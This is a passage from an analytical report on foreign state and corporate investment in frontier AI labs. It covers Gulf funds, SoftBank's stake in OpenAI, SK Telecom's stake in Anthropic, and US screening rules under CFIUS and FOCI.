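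That decision became public through a leaked internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025, and WIRED published much of it in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei admitted that the plan would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he wasn't "thrilled about it".

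Six weeks later QIA (2025) announced that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round. MGX co-led the February 2026 round. According to Varghese, MGX already held a stake by then, although EnterpriseAM knew of no earlier Gulf backer except QIA. Both funds invested again in May, though Anthropic left QIA off its list of significant investors. MGX bought more shares in the November listing.

When WIRED published the message, Anthropic hadn't said whether it had also changed its mind about Saudi Arabia, and no Saudi fund appears among the investors it has named since. But Anthropic now rents computing power from SpaceX, and Humain's stake in xAI became SpaceX shares. Unless Humain has sold them, a Saudi state-backed company owns a tiny part of one of Anthropic's suppliers. A lab can refuse a country's investment fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to avoid every supplier in which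 that country has invested.

### Amodei's case for taking the money

Amodei's argument starts from the need for capital. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". His estimate was plausible, since QIA alone managed more than five times that amount.

The need was real in 2025 but had mostly gone by the end of 2026. By October 2026 Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised, and its listing a month later added tens of billions more, so it could almost certainly have done without MGX. But Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, when the company's value was well below $200 billion. A large cash reserve also helps a lab persuade suppliers to sign contracts worth far more than its revenue.

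A deeper objection is that a lab shouldn't assume it ought to stay on the frontier. Anthropic's usual answer is that someone will build these systems, and that a company worried about the dangers can influence the industry only if its models are among the best. Readers who reject that answer will find little in the rest of the argument persuasive.

Amodei's next premise is that rivals would take the money anyway. He had wanted the US government to block large data centres in the Gulf because, without "a central authority blocking them", companies would compete for closer ties with Gulf governments. That effort failed. He concluded that Anthropic could support banning a practice for everyone and still adopt it once others had.

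This is consistent, just as a person can want higher taxes for everyone without sending the government extra money. But every lab can reason the same way, and each one that does gives the others another excuse. The argument would also justify almost anything a rival did first. Amodei's own limit was to accept Gulf shareholders but not to put data centres in the region. He had opposed such data centres, along with chip sales to China, because he thought it dangerous to hand the AI "supply chain" to authoritarian governments, which could use it for military dominance.

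The consistency also depends on whether Anthropic keeps arguing for the rule. In May 2026, the month it announced MGX's latest purchase, Anthropic published a policy paper urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused the company of a double standard because the paper warned about the Chinese Communist Party but never mentioned that Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic. Anthropic had publicly named MGX as a co-leader of its February round, but the omission was awkward in a paper about authoritarian governments. People also dispute whether monarchies like Abu Dhabi can belong to a coalition of democracies.

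Amodei's last premise is that a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" would give Gulf states no leverage. This is right about leverage through votes.

Amodei himself raised the best objection. He wrote that investors could gain "some soft power" through "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds", and he worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He proposed that Anthropic find out how much it could raise without concessions and then "hold firm if they ask".

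A fund may never have to ask a lab for favours. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that it will want $10 billion more from a fund, and that the fund's terms would save it $500 million compared with the next-best investor. The fund's goodwill is then worth about $250 million to the lab. That is far too little to justify a major concession, such as moving its training runs to Abu Dhabi. But it could easily justify softening a public statement or staying silent on some question of export policy, since the lab would lose almost nothing by doing so. The fund would not need to make a threat, and there would be no record of the favour.

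The sum at stake is much larger if no other investor is willing to pay. A lab that can't raise money elsewhere may fall behind the frontier, so even large concessions can seem reasonable to it. Anthropic's listing therefore weakened this kind of influence over the company, which can now sell shares to almost anyone. OpenAI still raises money privately, and Varghese counts five follow-on investments in it by MGX.

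Anthropic does not discuss Abu Dhabi in its policy paper. Soft power could explain the omission, but so could sales to the Gulf or a wish to avoid another fight with a US administration friendly to Abu Dhabi. A better test of soft power would be whether Anthropic publicly opposes a particular Gulf data centre that its shareholders want.

The argument also doesn't address the drawback of enriching the investor. Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. MGX's $20 billion gain shows how large the benefit can be, and Abu Dhabi can spend that money on anything, even without any influence over Anthropic.

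### Research on state investors

Economists have studied whether companies do worse after a state fund buys their shares. They usually start with the share price on the days around the announcement. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 3% while the market rises 1%, its "abnormal return" is 2 percentage points, which is roughly how much investors think the news has changed the company's value.

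In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson compared about 1,000 share purchases by state funds between 1980 and 2012 with nearly 6,000 by private financial investors. Share prices rose when a state fund invested, but less than after a comparable private purchase. Over the next three years, the companies' return on assets and sales growth declined. The gap in share-price gains was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. The economists concluded that political influence reduces a company's value.

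In *Friends or Foes?*, Kotter and Lel (2011) also found that share prices rose when a state fund's investment was announced, but they found no substantial long-run effect on performance or governance. They concluded that state funds behave much like passive institutional investors. Who runs a fund does seem to affect where it invests. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) examined 2,662 investments by 29 funds from 1984 to 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers.

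Politics may also affect where funds invest abroad. In *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment*, Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) modelled first whether a fund invests in a country, then how much. Political relations mattered mainly for the first step. Unexpectedly, funds tended to choose countries with which their own governments had weaker relations. The researchers took this as a sign of motives other than profit. It could also be partly diversification, since a state already depends on friendly countries for trade and may want to invest its savings elsewhere.

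These results are only weak evidence about AI companies. The studies of company value used listed companies, whereas the state funds bought most of their lab shares privately, with no market price to react. The choice of country is also less revealing in AI, because a fund that wants a stake in a frontier lab has few options outside the United States. If the 2015 results do apply to AI, small stakes without board seats are the least worrying case. EnterpriseAM asked in February whether MGX would get seats on the labs' boards, which would be a much more worrying sign than another purchase of shares.

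The bigger problem is that the studies measure harm to shareholders. A state could get early access to a lab's model, or the lab's silence about the state's human-rights record, without lowering the lab's profits. The state might even raise those profits by becoming a large customer. A study of share prices alone would not detect this kind of influence.

### Data centres on Gulf soil

A state that hosts a lab's data centres has more practical power than one that holds a few percent of its shares. Stargate UAE, the G42 and OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi, is meant to draw one gigawatt and is part of a campus of up to five gigawatts. Hancock put the cost of the campus at around $30 billion and reported that the first 200 megawatts should be running before the end of 2026. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to buy up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon alone.

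Using a data center in another country exposes a lab to risks that selling shares to MGX does not. The host state controls the land, the electricity and the law, so it could slow a permit, demand a share of the computing capacity or send inspectors into the building. The machines might also hold a copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who stole that copy could run the model without the lab's safeguards.

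The economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described a similar pattern, the "obsolescing bargain", among mining and oil companies. A foreign company can bargain hard before it builds a mine because the host wants the investment. Once the mine is built, the company can't take it away, so the host can demand better terms. The pattern only partly fits data centres, because a mine can produce for decades while AI chips fall behind within a few years. Abu Dhabi will keep needing new American chips, and Washington can refuse to license them. Abu Dhabi would therefore gain most by using its leverage once, in a crisis, but would then lose much of the campus's future value.

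A lab's risk also depends on how much of its computing capacity is in the Gulf. OpenAI could probably cope with losing the site at 200 megawatts, but losing it at five gigawatts could seriously delay a new model. Amodei's distinction between taking the Gulf's money and building there is therefore reasonable, even if it was also convenient for a company that needed the money.

But MGX can also become a supplier outside the UAE. It and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand the company. In France, MGX plans to build up to three gigawatts of capacity with Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance, and Mistral will get priority access. A lab that accepted MGX as a purely financial investor could later end up renting capacity from it.

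### How American partners changed G42

The companies and their home government can also influence the investor's state. G42 used to work with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and held shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that it could pass advanced technology on to China. In October 2023, the US government extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to the UAE and many other countries, so G42 needed US approval for the chips it most wanted.

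That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company couldn't work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board. The deal came with a security agreement, negotiated with the US and UAE governments, on how G42 would use the technology.

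American pressure led G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon, to replace suppliers and sell its shares in Chinese companies. No Gulf fund is publicly known to have obtained comparable concessions from an American lab. The difference is that G42 depended on American chips, while the labs could raise money elsewhere. However, the UAE didn't have to cut all its ties with China. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm also linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had managed G42's Chinese investments, so some of the ties may have moved within Abu Dhabi.

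This gave American officials a good reason to welcome Gulf investment. Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs described states such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "geopolitical swing states", NBC New York reported. If a swing state has billions of dollars invested in American labs and needs American chips, it has more to lose by siding with China.

### Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family's business

Sheikh Tahnoon also has financial ties to the family of the US president. In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family co-founded and partly owns, announced that MGX would pay for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's digital token. Each token is meant to be worth a dollar. The issuer holds dollars in reserve to back the tokens and keeps the interest, which on $2 billion at 4% would be about $80 million a year for as long as the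 tokens stayed in use.

The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct tie in January 2026. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. About $187 million of the first half of the payment went to Trump family entities, according to the newspaper. Four months after the agreement, the Trump administration and the UAE announced the Abu Dhabi campus and a plan to give the country far more American chips than the previous administration had allowed.

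World Liberty said that Trump had no part in the sale and that the sale had nothing to do with chip policy. The White House said that the president's children manage his assets and that there was no conflict of interest. Trump told reporters that he didn't know about the investment and that his family handled such matters. A person familiar with Sheikh Tahnoon's side told the newspaper that nobody had discussed the deal with Trump.

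The timing doesn't show whether the investment affected the policy, because an administration that wanted to keep the UAE away from Chinese suppliers might have approved the chips anyway. But the president's family received money from a foreign official who stood to gain from the president's decisions, and that is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed any of them. A foreign state that invests in a lab could also influence it through the US government, which decides where advanced chips can go and which companies win its contracts. With enough goodwill in Washington, the state could help or hurt the lab without using its votes as a shareholder. No public evidence shows the UAE trying to do this to any of the three labs.

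## SoftBank and SK Telecom: telecom companies as investors

Private companies can also want more from a lab than a rising share price. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest foreign shareholder, and SK Telecom, which backed Anthropic in 2023, both run mobile networks, SoftBank through a Japanese subsidiary. SoftBank has spent more than 300 times as much on OpenAI as SK Telecom has on Anthropic, and most of SoftBank's value now lies in its shares in other technology companies.

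### What a telecom company wants from a lab

Mobile operators in rich countries can find few new customers because nearly everyone already has a phone. But a frontier lab can help them with their expensive call centres, thousands of business customers, and buildings with fibre and electricity.

Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) described a version of Claude for telecom work such as customer service and marketing. Anthropic planned to make it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of specialised examples. The training would use feedback from SK Telecom's experts on Claude's answers. The Asia Business Daily reported that SK Telecom would also sell Claude to Korean companies, and that the joint model would serve a group of telecom companies including Deutsche Telekom, Singapore's Singtel and the UAE's e&.

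By August 2024 SK Telecom had finished a Korean-language telecom model and was refining it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Operating Profit 537.5 Billion KRW... "Data Center and Cloud Achievements" (Comprehensive)*. It is unclear how much Anthropic contributed to the model. SoftBank had joined the same group's joint venture in June, three months before it began investing in OpenAI.

SoftBank later made a similar arrangement with OpenAI. In February 2025 it said that its companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. The two also planned a joint venture to supply businesses in Japan with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2026 earnings summary* lists the venture among SoftBank's projects.

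Data centres may now matter more to both companies than customised models do. A data centre costs billions before it earns any rent, and banks lend more readily to a builder that already has a large tenant. SK Telecom (2026) announced plans for up to 15 gigawatts of capacity in South Korea, starting in 2029. It intends to sign customers first, with Anthropic an obvious candidate, and then use their contracts to attract outside capital.

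### What the home government can make them do

The Japanese and South Korean governments do not appoint the managers of SoftBank or SK Telecom. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, runs the company and owns roughly a third of its shares. SK Group's holding company and associated shareholders own about 31% of SK Telecom, foreign investors about 39%, and South Korea's National Pension Service about 7%. A state fund can give up some profit for a political goal if its government approves. If managers at SoftBank or SK Telecom did the same, they would be spending other shareholders' money, and those shareholders could sue.

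The Japanese and South Korean governments can still put pressure on SoftBank and SK Telecom, because telecom companies need radio licences and deal with regulators constantly. In 2024, after a data leak at the operator of the messaging app LINE, Japan's communications ministry twice asked the operator to review its ownership. SoftBank's telecom arm and the South Korean company Naver jointly owned the operator's parent company. The requests weren't legally binding, but SoftBank opened talks about buying some of Naver's shares. The South Korean government objected to the pressure on Naver, and in July LINE's operator told the ministry that it couldn't change its ownership soon.

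Governments can also offer money or business. The South Korean government's project to build national AI models uses a cluster of chips that SK Telecom runs, according to SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026). In February 2026 the US government announced that money Japan had promised in a trade deal would finance a huge gas power plant that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would run near Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy also plans to build data centres for OpenAI nearby. Japan's government could therefore have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth without owning shares in it.

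Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean government appears to have a general power to tell a company how to vote its shares in a foreign lab, or to make it hand over the lab's secrets for strategic purposes. Courts in both countries can order companies to produce evidence in criminal cases, and either parliament could pass a broader law, but it would have to do so in public. Sheikh Tahnoon, by contrast, can give MGX instructions as its chairman.

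Outsiders also know more about private companies' holdings than about sovereign investors'. SK Telecom tells South Korean regulators exactly how many Anthropic shares it owns, while outsiders have to work out the size of MGX's stake from its reported gains.

Many telecom companies, however, are partly state-owned. Temasek owns about half of Singtel, and an Emirati government fund owns 60% of e&. In June 2026 SK Telecom launched an AI investment fund with Japan's NTT and Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, according to Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration*. Japan's government owns about a third of NTT, and Taiwan's owns a similar share of Chunghwa. There is no public sign that the fund has invested in a frontier lab, but it could let a private company and two governments invest in one together.

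### How SoftBank paid for 13% of OpenAI

SoftBank paid OpenAI $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion that December, which brought its share to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The price valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank then made three payments of $10 billion each, on April 1, July 1 and October 1, 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion.

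SoftBank's second $30 billion bought a much smaller stake than its first. The 2026 round raised OpenAI's valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion and diluted SoftBank's existing 11% stake to about 9.4%. SoftBank's $30 billion in that round added about 3.5 percentage points, bringing its stake to about 13%.

SoftBank made these purchases through its second Vision Fund, which it financed almost entirely itself. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi invested in the first fund, so their investment doesn't give them an indirect stake in OpenAI.

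SoftBank borrowed much of the money it invested in OpenAI in 2026. In March it arranged a $40 billion bridge facility, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term funding, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It borrowed July's entire payment this way, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). In September it obtained an $11.87 billion two-year loan from about 20 banks and prepared to repay the $25.9 billion it still owed on the bridge loans, Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reported. It funded the October payment with bonds sold in foreign currencies, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

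Another loan, for $10 billion, relied on the value of the OpenAI shares themselves. In an ordinary margin loan, the borrower pledges shares and the lender can demand cash if their price falls. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion against shares worth $20 billion and requires the loan to be no more than half their value. If the shares fall to $14 billion, the borrower must repay $3 billion. Such a loan is easy to arrange for shares on a stock exchange, because the bank can see their price every day and sell them if it has to.

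OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, and several lenders balked. SoftBank cut its loan target to as little as $6 billion in May, then went back to $10 billion and offered to guarantee the debt itself, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). The guarantee would let the lenders pursue SoftBank for whatever the shares didn't cover.

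In the end SoftBank got its $10 billion without formally pledging its OpenAI shares. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, explained that the stated collateral is the borrower's cash account, but that a big fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares can force the borrower to add cash or repay. If SoftBank defaults, the banks have no direct claim to the shares, so they shouldn't end up among OpenAI's main shareholders. But bad news at OpenAI could drain cash from SoftBank just when other lenders were becoming nervous.

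### Who depends on whom

OpenAI relied heavily on SoftBank in 2025, when SoftBank supplied $30 billion of a $41 billion funding round. In 2026 SoftBank supplied another $30 billion, about a quarter of a $122 billion round. OpenAI would have struggled to replace that money quickly, but Amazon had promised more than SoftBank, and SoftBank has now paid its full commitment to both rounds. As a shareholder, SoftBank now has little influence over OpenAI beyond its choice to stay out of the next round.

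Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $79.6 billion at the end of March 2026. That was roughly 21% of SoftBank's total assets, which were then about $380 billion according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI also produced $42.1 billion of the Vision Fund business's roughly $46 billion in gains that year.

By the end of September SoftBank valued the stake at $99.6 billion, but all of the increase came from the $20 billion it had invested in the meantime. Its paper profit was about $45 billion on both dates. SoftBank as a whole lost $7 billion between July and September, according to *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026).

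SoftBank could probably survive a bad year at OpenAI. Its policy is to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. A company of roughly SoftBank's size might have holdings worth $450 billion, including $110 billion of OpenAI shares, and net debt of $90 billion, or 20% of its holdings. If the OpenAI shares lost half their value, the ratio would rise to about 23%. If the other holdings also fell by a quarter, it would reach 29%. The second case is quite plausible because SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, whose shares would probably fall along with OpenAI's.

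SoftBank has more leverage over OpenAI through its data centres than through its shares. In January 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI has since agreed to long leases on SoftBank-backed sites in Texas and Ohio. Singh reported that SB Energy is expected to build, own and run a complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The complex would have a capacity of eight gigawatts, eight times that planned for Stargate UAE.

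If OpenAI comes to rely on the Ohio site, SB Energy could hurt OpenAI by building slowly or arguing over repairs, and OpenAI would find it very hard to replace eight gigawatts at short notice. But SoftBank would need OpenAI's rent to pay for the buildings, and few other tenants could use a site that large. SoftBank would also be damaging its own investment, as Amazon would if it hurt Anthropic. For now SoftBank needs OpenAI to succeed more than OpenAI needs SoftBank's next investment, though a finished campus could make their dependence on each other more equal.

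### SK Telecom's small stake in Anthropic

At the end of June 2026, SK Telecom held 3,860,330 Anthropic shares with a book value of 3.505 trillion won, according to its half-year filing, as reported in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법* (전, 2026). The book value had risen by 2.13 trillion won in six months, of which 1.99 trillion won was a gain on shares and 139.9 billion won (roughly $90 million) was a new purchase.

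성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*, put the purchase at 157,189 shares for 133.9 billion won, but only the higher sum fits the change in book value. SK Telecom presumably bought the shares in Anthropic's May funding round, which it said in June it had joined. Its chief executive said Anthropic had offered it the chance to take part because it was an early investor, DigitalToday reported.

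Anthropic split each of its shares into ten on 17 September, so SK Telecom's June holding became about 38.6 million shares, worth about $3.2 billion at the $83 listing price. According to *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026), the stake was worth about $3.75 billion at the first day's closing price, and SK Telecom had paid about $200 million for it in total. Some Korean reports put the holding closer to 40 million shares because a clause may have protected SK Telecom's first investment against dilution, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

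Reports put SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic at either 0.2% or 0.3%, and both can be right. It owned 0.29% of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, or 0.21% when unissued shares are included. In 2023 it owned about 2%. If its shares are Class A, it can cast about 0.23% of the general vote.

The stake matters much more to SK Telecom. In June an analyst estimated that the stake was worth 17% to 18% of SK Telecom's market value, according to Herald Business' *SK Telecom reappraised as AI play from defensive telecom stock*. The paper gain in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice the company's operating profit for all of 2025.

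SK Telecom could use the money from selling its Anthropic stake for its data centres, but a sale might weaken the two companies' partnership. Lee reported that SK Telecom was weighing a sale, while 전 cited an industry source who said it wasn't considering one at the moment. On 4 November its chief financial officer had said only that the decision would depend on possible business with Anthropic, market conditions and the money SK Telecom needed for growth.

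In July 2026 SK Telecom and Anthropic also signed a memorandum on building a data centre of about a gigawatt in South Korea, according to Kim (2026), in *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic*. SK Group announced it at a summit in San Francisco that President Lee Jae-myung attended, and its chairman also met Sam Altman that day. The companies have no confirmed contract that sets the capacity or duration. Dario Amodei's objection to building in authoritarian countries wouldn't apply to South Korea, but the government there would still have power over the site as its host.

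SK Group has another tie to Anthropic through SK hynix, the memory-chip maker. Lee wrote that the May investments by SK hynix and Samsung are reportedly worth billions of dollars each, far more than SK Telecom has invested. If Anthropic ever made a concession to SK Group, it would probably be in exchange for memory chips, and SK Telecom's shares would matter little.

| | SoftBank in OpenAI | SK Telecom in Anthropic |
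|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $64.6 billion | About $200 million |
| Share of the lab | About 13% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Part of the lab's 2026 private round | About 25% | About 0.14% |
| Importance to the investor | 21% of total assets (March 2026) | 17–18% of market value (June 2026) |
| Business ties | Data-centre leases, joint venture in Japan | Telecom model, resale of Claude, data-centre memorandum |

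### Whether either investor changed a lab's policy

The clearest documented case is SoftBank's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which made the size of a second payment depend on whether OpenAI reorganised how its for-profit arm divided profits. The payment, including the share from SoftBank's co-investors, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI did so by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances, and no more than $10 billion otherwise. The reorganisation, completed in October 2025, replaced OpenAI's limits on investors' earnings with ordinary shares. SoftBank paid in full in December.

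A possible loss of $20 billion gave OpenAI a strong reason to meet the deadline, but OpenAI already wanted the change, which made its shares easier to sell to any investor. SoftBank's condition also didn't determine who would control the company. OpenAI had planned to free the business from its non-profit parent's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, and SoftBank still paid. The attorneys general seem to have had more effect on control of OpenAI than SoftBank, its largest foreign investor.

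OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is evidence against SoftBank's influence. A listing would have given SoftBank's OpenAI shares a market price and made it easier to borrow against them or sell them. When Altman ruled it out in September, citing safety, SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 13% on the next trading day, Business Standard reported. Wider worries about AI may have caused some of that fall, since other executives were also calling for slower development. SoftBank may have agreed with the delay. But it had $54.6 billion in OpenAI and another $10 billion due within weeks, which it still paid on time.

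There is no public evidence that SK Telecom changed any of Anthropic's policies. It got a customised model, the right to sell Claude and talks about a data centre, all of which a large customer could have obtained without owning shares. It also joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted access programme, although its access to the Mythos model became controversial because of SK Telecom's alleged ties to China. Confidentiality agreements cover the terms of its shares and the data-centre talks, so a concession could have gone unnoticed.

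SK Telecom's shares in Anthropic don't seem to have given it first claim on Anthropic's business in South Korea. In October 2026 the technology-services company LG CNS became the first Korean company to gain preferred status in Anthropic's partner programme, according to Lee. LG's venture arm had also invested in Anthropic in 2023, which may have helped. But LG CNS had already adopted Claude across much of LG and was selling it to other companies, and that probably better explains its preferred status.

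## How governments screen foreign investors

Neither SoftBank nor SK Telecom has visibly taken control of a lab's decisions, but officials who screen foreign investment consider what an investor could do with its stake. They can stop or change a deal in advance. In the United States, this is the job of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. Companies that do classified work face a separate test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

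### What CFIUS counts as control

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business in any industry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide "important matters", whether or not the holder uses it. That power can come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together. Important matters include selling the company's main assets, choosing new lines of business, ending significant contracts, and hiring or dismissing people with access to sensitive technology.

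Whether an investor has control depends on its rights as well as the size of its stake. In the code's examples, a foreign company with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the business's significant contracts, and one with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution.

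CFIUS can also consider several investors together. Five unrelated foreign investors with 10% each don't control a company merely because their shares add up to half, but they do if they have agreed to vote as a bloc. CFIUS considers whether the same state owns the investors, too. Singapore owns both GIC and Temasek, so CFIUS could treat their stakes in Anthropic as related.

The control rules don't cover a stake of 10% or less if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. A fund that buys 3% but plans to influence the company doesn't qualify for this exemption.

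### Smaller stakes in sensitive companies

Until 2018, CFIUS could do little about an investor that lacked control. Congress then gave CFIUS authority over four more kinds of deal, listed in the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019). One is a non-controlling investment in a company that works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

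CFIUS can review such an investment if it gives the foreigner any one of three things, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings or a right to nominate a director
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, data or infrastructure, other than by voting shares

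Financial results don't count as technical information, so a fund can receive a lab's quarterly accounts without bringing its investment under these rules. A description of how the lab trains its models could count if the models are a critical technology.

Whether an AI company qualifies depends largely on export controls, because most technologies on the "critical" list already need an export licence. A company can also qualify through the data it holds, such as health or financial records on more than a million people. A lab with hundreds of millions of users probably qualifies on one of these grounds, though its lawyers could argue about particular products.

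Investors from a few countries are exempt from the rules on non-controlling stakes. The Treasury named Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as "excepted foreign states" in 2020 and added New Zealand in 2022. CFIUS can still review deals in which investors from these countries take control of a company. None of the labs' large foreign investors comes from these four countries. Japan and South Korea, though treaty allies of the United States, were not on the list.

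### When an investor has to file

Most filings are voluntary. Investors often file anyway, because CFIUS can review a deal after it closes and force a sale, but rarely reopens one it has cleared. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, sometimes followed by a 45-day investigation. If CFIUS recommends blocking the deal, the president has 15 days to decide.

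Some investors must file a declaration at least 30 days before a deal closes, and the fine for not doing so can be as large as the deal. One rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, applies to state-backed investors that acquire a "substantial interest" in a sensitive company. The code's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* limits this to deals in which the investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in the American company and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor.

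A small difference in ownership can determine whether an investor meets the second threshold. Suppose a state owns 75% of a holding company, which owns 51% of the investor. The rules treat the holding company as the investor's parent, and therefore as owning all of it, so the state's interest is 75%. If the holding company owned only 49%, the state's interest would be 36.75% (75% × 49%), and the investor wouldn't have to file under this rule.

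The 25% threshold is too high to matter much for the largest labs. If CFIUS applied it to Anthropic's general vote, a state fund would need about half of the Class A shares to reach it, which would cost roughly $350 billion at the listing price. No state fund has come close to that.

The other mandatory rule can apply to much smaller stakes. It covers companies that develop a critical technology they would need a licence to export to the investor's country. An investor in such a company must file if its stake comes with one of the three rights above. The investor's owners also matter. If a technology needs a licence for export to one country but not another, a buyer based in the second country may still have to file when a citizen of the first owns 25% of the buyer.

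### The fast track for allied investors

In the America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump promised closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and an "expedited 'fast-track' process based on objective standards" for investors from friendly countries, as quoted in Mondaq's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*. The Treasury announced the fast-track scheme, called the Known Investor Program, that May and asked for public comments in February 2026, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). In September 2026, an official said the US expected to introduce it in 2027, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*.

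Under the scheme, an investor that often deals with CFIUS would give it information about itself before any particular purchase, so that officials could start work early. This would speed up reviews, which matters when a funding round closes within weeks. The investor would still have to file when the rules required it, and CFIUS could review the same deals as before.

According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, the proposed criteria would require investors to have a history of filings, a clean compliance record and few ties to adversary countries through their owners, managers, staff or suppliers. The 2025 policy likewise encourages allied and partner investors that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", as quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

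These criteria concern an investor's distance from China and a few other states, and they don't require its home country to be a democracy. So MGX might qualify as easily as a Japanese company, although officials would presumably ask about G42's former Chinese suppliers. Humain may be too new to have much history with CFIUS.

### FOCI and classified work

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information on a government contract. The agency responsible for the clearance, usually the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, checks whether a foreign interest could use its position to gain access to secrets or disrupt the work. Like CFIUS, the agency considers that power even if nobody has used it.

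The company fills in a form about its foreign ties. It must list foreigners who own 5% or more of any class of its shares, as well as its foreign directors, contracts with foreign parties and debts to foreign lenders. It must also say whether a single foreign customer provides 5% or more of its revenue. A FOCI review can therefore find some kinds of dependence that an ordinary CFIUS review of a share purchase would not.

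If there is a problem, the agency and the company agree on a remedy that fits the foreign holder's power.

| Remedy | Foreign holder's position | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | No right to a board seat | Formally exclude the holder from classified information |
| Security control agreement | Can name a director but doesn't effectively control the company | Add an independent American director and a security committee |
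| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the company | Give independent directors more seats than the owner's representatives; get extra approval for the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effectively controls the company | Let American citizens with clearances cast the owner's votes |

A proxy board is the most severe of these. The foreign owner keeps the profits and a say in a few basic matters, such as selling the company, but has almost no part in running it.

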